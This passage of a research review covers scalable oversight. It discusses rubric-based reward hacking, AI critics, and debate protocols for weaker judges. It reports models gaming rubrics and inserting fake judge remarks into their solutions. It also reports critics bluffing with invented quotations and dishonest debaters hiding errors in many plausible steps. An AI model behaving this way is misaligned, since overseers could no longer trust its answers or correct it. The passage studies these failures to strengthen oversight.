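The failure clauses in ProRubric are one attempt to penalise what the criteria don't mention. Each group of criteria ends with a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. With these clauses, recommending a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. But removing them lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The clauses also depend on someone foreseeing the failure, which a manager usually couldn't do.

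*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for rubric failures automatically before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer says Paris. An answer that says Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks, so the revised rubric also checks the location. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

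The revised rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best earlier method. The rubrics barely grew in length, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Models trained on the revised rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. When the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a bad answer, accuracy dropped to 71.7%. An overseer who wants to improve a list might likewise learn more from a terrible plan that satisfies it than from thinking about what could go wrong. But someone has to recognise that the plan is terrible, and here that was a model, whose mistakes can end up in the rubric.

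In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric unchanged but randomly ignore some of its criteria at each training step, so that no trick for meeting a particular criterion works every time. They evaluated the models with a stronger grader than the one used in training. Without dropout, the stronger grader's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. Late in training, the model averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% when half the criteria were dropped at each step. In science, dropout raised the late average from 50.4% to 57.4%. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse medical results than dropping none.

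Rubrics often have more than one criterion for the same thing, which weakens dropout. If three criteria are nearly the same and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block fixes this and further improved the results in both subjects.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it, and the models' best scores were about the same with and without it. A developer who could identify the peak and stop training there would do about as well without dropout. The stronger grader also used a rubric, so the study shows that dropout helps when the grader is easily fooled, but it provides little evidence on whether dropout helps when the rubric omits something important.

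### Questions with no honest answer

A rubric can also reward an unsupported conclusion. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks in which the evidence doesn't support the answer that the question demands. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents it supplies contain no trials of prevention. The honest response is that nobody can calculate the probability from these documents.

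Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that awarded points for answering 0.0%, reasoning that no trials meant no effect. Another model, which could see the rubric, answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. As with the request for a program that handles every database query, the rubric missed the one fact that changed how everything else should be judged.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. A rubric counted as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, even the best model's rubrics were exploited 36% of the time. Telling models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for the three models tested, but only to between 22% and 49%.

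On the same 45 tasks, the attacking model never exploited rubrics based on a written statement of what the evidence did and didn't support. So a rubric can withstand a deliberate attack if its author knows the limits of the evidence. But that is close to knowing the answer, and an overseer doesn't know the answer. Nobody trained a model in this study, but training searches for high-scoring answers much as the attacking model did, with many more attempts.

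### How far to trust the judges

In nearly all of this research, models judged whether training had made the answers better or worse. Some researchers compared these judges with people. The judges on Mahmoud's panel agreed with medical and science experts about individual criteria roughly as well as experts agree with each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the main judge scored 0.62 on a measure of agreement with doctors, against 0.65 for the average doctor. The gap was wider on complex answers (0.45 against 0.57), which matters because trained models write long answers.

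The result can also depend heavily on the judge. Qin and colleagues gave three models the same attacking answers and asked which were dishonest. The share of exploited rubrics was 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on the model. The sizes of these effects are therefore uncertain, but two research groups using different models and judges both found that medical answers got worse as coverage rose. Both groups took their medical training rubrics from the same collection, though, so other rubrics might give different results. The models they trained were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters. For a much more capable model, giving a good answer might be easier than padding a bad one, but such a model might also be better at finding what a grader will accept.

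### What a pass and a flag are worth after training

A pass is much less informative after training, because the model learns to cover the list whether or not the rest of the answer is sound. In Mahmoud's study, an overseer who chose medical answers by their rubric scores would usually have picked the trained model, but judges without the rubric thought its answers were worse.

Flags for individual missing items are more reliable, because the graders' mistakes were mostly in giving credit wrongly. In the dropout experiments, the training grader wrongly failed an answer on no more than 3.1% of criteria, but wrongly credited it on around 40% in the late stages of medical training. If such a grader flags a plan for ignoring the kidneys, the plan probably does ignore them. Whether that is a fault still depends on whether the kidneys belong on the list. The flags also become rarer as the model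 learns to mention everything, as in the numerical example of an omission check.

But overseers have less reason to reject an answer because its total score is lower. In Mahmoud's comparison of the two medical models, on 304 of 432 prompts (70%), a majority of the panel favoured the trained model's answer when they used the rubric and the untrained model's answer when they didn't. On those prompts, an overseer who always kept the higher-scoring answer would have rejected the one the panel preferred without the rubric.

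An overseer could keep a list useful by leaving part of it out of training. The ordinary HealthBench score went up, but the doctors' criteria revealed the fall in appropriateness because no one had trained the model to meet them. The manager could let developers train on kidney function and drug interactions, and save heart rhythm for checking finished plans. The saved items would have to be quite different from the others, since a model trained to mention kidney function will probably also mention the blood test that measures it.

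## Can AI critics supply the considerations an overseer misses?

If a developer leaves heart rhythm out of the training rubric to use it as a check, someone still has to remember to check it. The hospital manager might not, but a second AI could read each plan and point out what is missing. People recognise far more considerations than they list, so the manager might do well enough by judging only whether the critic's points matter.

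In experiments, AI critics help some judges reject wrong answers. But an AI's reasoning easily misleads people, and critics trained to win arguments learn to raise trivial or false points.

### From one critic to two debaters

Suppose a plan includes an antibiotic that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the patient already takes another drug that can do the same. A critic objects that the plan ignores this. The manager can read the plan to check whether it mentions the problem, and can ask a pharmacist whether both drugs have this effect. The manager must then judge whether the objection is relevant, which seems easy, since anyone can see that a dangerous heart rhythm matters.

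But the critic could make a false point about blood type sound just as serious. A critic rewarded whenever the manager accepts an objection also has an incentive to object to good plans.

*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a second AI to defend the plan. If the critic brings up blood type, the defender can reply that it is irrelevant to antibiotics. If the defender says that the patient's heart tracing was normal, the critic can point out that it was taken before the other drug was prescribed. Each debater gains by exposing what the other left out, and the argument narrows until it depends on something the manager can check, such as the date on the tracing. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

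### What people do with an AI's help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of an AI's report help people check facts. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, and different groups saw different parts of its report. The main results are for the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdict was right for 60.5% of them.

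Some people saw only the search results and quotations. When the assistant's verdict, which they did not see, was right, they judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong people did significantly worse than with no help at all. Another group saw two reports arguing for opposite verdicts, in effect a one-round debate. The reports made no clear difference, perhaps because people ignored them.

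This is encouraging for relevance-level oversight, because the most useful assistant supplied facts that bore on the answer and left the verdict to people. But people were already better than the AI at judging these particular sentences, so the result is weak evidence about overseers who are far less able than the AI. The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, the quotations no longer helped, and the full report made people less accurate.

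In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested 106 freelancers who knew much less than GPT-4 about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each problem, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the problem online. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Those given the questions got 73% of the answers right, and the others got 74%. Someone who agreed with GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%.

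In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. One person wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. A manager who looks into a plan and finds no objection could make the same mistake.

Experts reviewed what GPT-4 suggested looking into for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly. For each question, they found at least one suggestion that was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, 39% of the suggestions were that useful, as were 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. People therefore had to pick out the useful suggestions themselves, which is the skill that Chi's physics novices lacked. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably make better suggestions. But the critic here was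 also the model that had given the wrong answers, and a critic is unlikely to question a mistake it shares.

Recchia and colleagues also cast doubt on a well-known success reported by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, in which people who could chat with a model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, the conversations that led to right answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6, and people did best when they didn't chat at all. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. That improves accuracy as long as the model is usually right, but it leaves the model's answers unchecked.

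William Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and Nat McAleese and colleagues reported the same for computer code in 2024. Critics also invented problems, and those that found more real faults tended to invent more. According to Jain and colleagues, the 2024 critic did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

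### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on problems whose answers a program can check. A strong model answered coding problems or visual puzzles, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this judge with one that was given only the strong model's defense of its own answer. The table gives the change, in percentage points, on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It also shows how often judges that reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

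| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checks for itself, no critic | Judge checks for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
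| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic made the judge 7 to 10 points less likely to accept a wrong answer, without making it reject many more right ones. This fits the view that relevance judgments are mainly useful for rejecting answers. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument hardly mattered, since in 94% to 99% of cases judges gave the same verdict whether they saw the full debate or only the critic's first statement.

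A judge can test an objection to a puzzle answer against the puzzle's worked examples, even if it could never have solved the puzzle. The manager has no such test for an objection about heart rhythm, and so may only summarise, as some of the judges did.

Critics can also miss the flaw. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test in which leading models compared pairs of machine-learning experiment designs that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choice depended partly on which design came first. They also favoured designs that were specific and followed conventional practice, even when those features contained the flaw.

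### Debates with human and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half began with a false belief about the subject. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements.

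Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, which was false half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. So debate corrected some false beliefs, although 57.6% is only slightly better than guessing. Judgments that people made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but these were only about a quarter of all judgments. Taking a majority vote among several people raised accuracy to 62.5%, while letting them discuss the debate afterwards did not improve it.

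Debate helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The very small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared judges who read a debate with judges who answered alone. Debate had a clear benefit mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

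When a judge hasn't read a text, a debater can supply a missing consideration by quoting the relevant passage, and the judge can usually tell what it implies. A critic could likewise help a manager who hasn't opened a patient's record by quoting the kidney result, but the manager would still lack the medical knowledge to interpret it.

### Critics that learn to win

A developer can also train both debaters on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. They kept the correct answers out of training, so they could use them to check whether the judge was being fooled.

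Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge by including remarks in its solutions that appeared to come from the judge. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

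During training, the critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. By late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers restricted it to 50 to 150 words. This also left it less room to explain subtle errors.

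They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The critic now mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily persuaded. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate again. This suggests that a defender is most useful to a manager who can't check a critic's claims. But checking whether a quotation appears in the plan is simple, and would have exposed some of these bluffs.

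### A false case made of plausible steps

Debate can fail even when the honest debater knows that the other side is wrong. Beth Barnes described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, and nobody can tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a huge number is the product of two secret primes, and a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false, but the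 honest debater can only guess which to challenge, and has a 10% chance of picking the right one. The dishonest debater then splits the challenged range into ten smaller ones, and the overall chance of finding the error falls to 1%.

Similarly, a critic of a treatment plan might know that plans like it usually go badly, but be unable to say which of its 30 plausible claims is false. A manager who accepts only specific objections would approve the plan.

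### Betting on the subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, which the researchers first proposed in 2025, removes the need to find the wrong step. It works in rounds:

1. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The other debater, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim to split further and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
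4. After the last split, a person judges a question small enough to answer directly.

In each round, the prover earns more the further off the estimator's probability is, provided the prover correctly said whether it was too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. A dishonest prover who picks a range at random will usually pick one that contains no factor. The estimator's 90% is then only 10 points too low, so the prover earns little. The estimator can therefore win without knowing where the factor is.

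However, an honest prover can lose in the same way. If a true claim depends on 100 correct steps, the estimator can give each step a 1% chance of being wrong and assume that no two errors occur together. Its estimates then imply that one step is certain to be wrong, and therefore that the conclusion is false, even though each estimate is off by only one percentage point.

The method therefore requires arguments to be *stable*, so that a small doubt about each subclaim creates only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. Three of the researchers later adopted this definition to correct an error they had found in the original main theorem.

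For simple arguments, ρ is the number of supporting subclaims divided by the minimum number that would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. The last column of the table assumes that the conclusion is false and that only that minimum number of subclaims is wrong.

| Argument | Fewest errors that overturn it | ρ | Chance that ten random checks find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and the majority decides | 17 | about 4 | 96% |
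| 50 of 99 studies support it, and the majority decides | 1 | 50 | 20% |
| All 100 steps have to be right | 1 | 100 | 10% |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a simpler procedure. The opponent either shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the argument loses, or picks a subclaim at random to examine, choosing some more often than others if necessary. This protects against a false claim on every question, whereas the earlier method does so only on average. But each round reduces the chance of exposing a lie. If ρ is 4, that chance could be as low as one in 64 after three rounds, and the debaters would have to repeat the debate about 190 times to have a 95% chance of catching the lie. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions about how people judge.

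These methods and an omission check have opposite strengths. In theory, an overseer can trust their approvals, because a false claim should hardly ever win, but they may reject a true claim that has no stable argument. Treatment plans often depend on unstable arguments. If a plan is safe only when 20 separate conditions all hold, ρ is 20, and debate takes no less work than checking all 20.

The theory also assumes that the person judges the final small question correctly, and that before the debate starts, everyone accepts the rule for combining the subclaims. That rule determines which subclaims matter and how much, so the proof takes the relevance judgments for granted.

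### Judging relevance as the gap grows

None of these experiments appears to have asked judges whether a critic's point would matter if true, separately from asking for a verdict. The experts who reviewed GPT-4's suggestions came closest to making this judgment, but they already knew the subject and the right answer. So there is no direct evidence on whether judgments of relevance become less accurate more slowly than verdicts do as the capability gap grows.

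The evidence on verdicts is mixed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how often oversight would succeed when the AI is 400 Elo points ahead and intermediate models help supervise it. The estimates are 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other tasks, including finding hidden flaws in code, and all of them fall further for stronger systems. Yet critics helped most in the two puzzle pairs, where the judge was furthest behind at solving the problems. Those puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, so the kind of task probably matters as well as the size of the gap. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against several judges and couldn't separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own ability.

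The format may matter too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models try to resolve their disagreements. The procedure did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but about 3% worse with two stronger judges. Weak judges may find it easier to follow an agreed explanation than to judge a debate. But an agreed explanation is less likely to mention a consideration that both models have missed or have an incentive to leave out.

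People may find it easier to judge a critique than an answer, and easier still to judge a critique of a critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that each step moves attention away from details and towards general principles. That could help a manager recognise a bad type of argument, but it wouldn't help in a dispute about how a particular drug affects the kidneys.

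*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) asked AI judges whether solutions to hard science problems used the reasoning the problems were meant to test, rather than whether the answers were right. A solution might instead find the right number by repeatedly narrowing a range, with no mistake in any step and none of the intended analysis. The judges tended to miss these shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability. Judging the method is not the same as judging relevance, but the result suggests that a question about an answer can be hard to judge even when it isn't about whether the answer is right.
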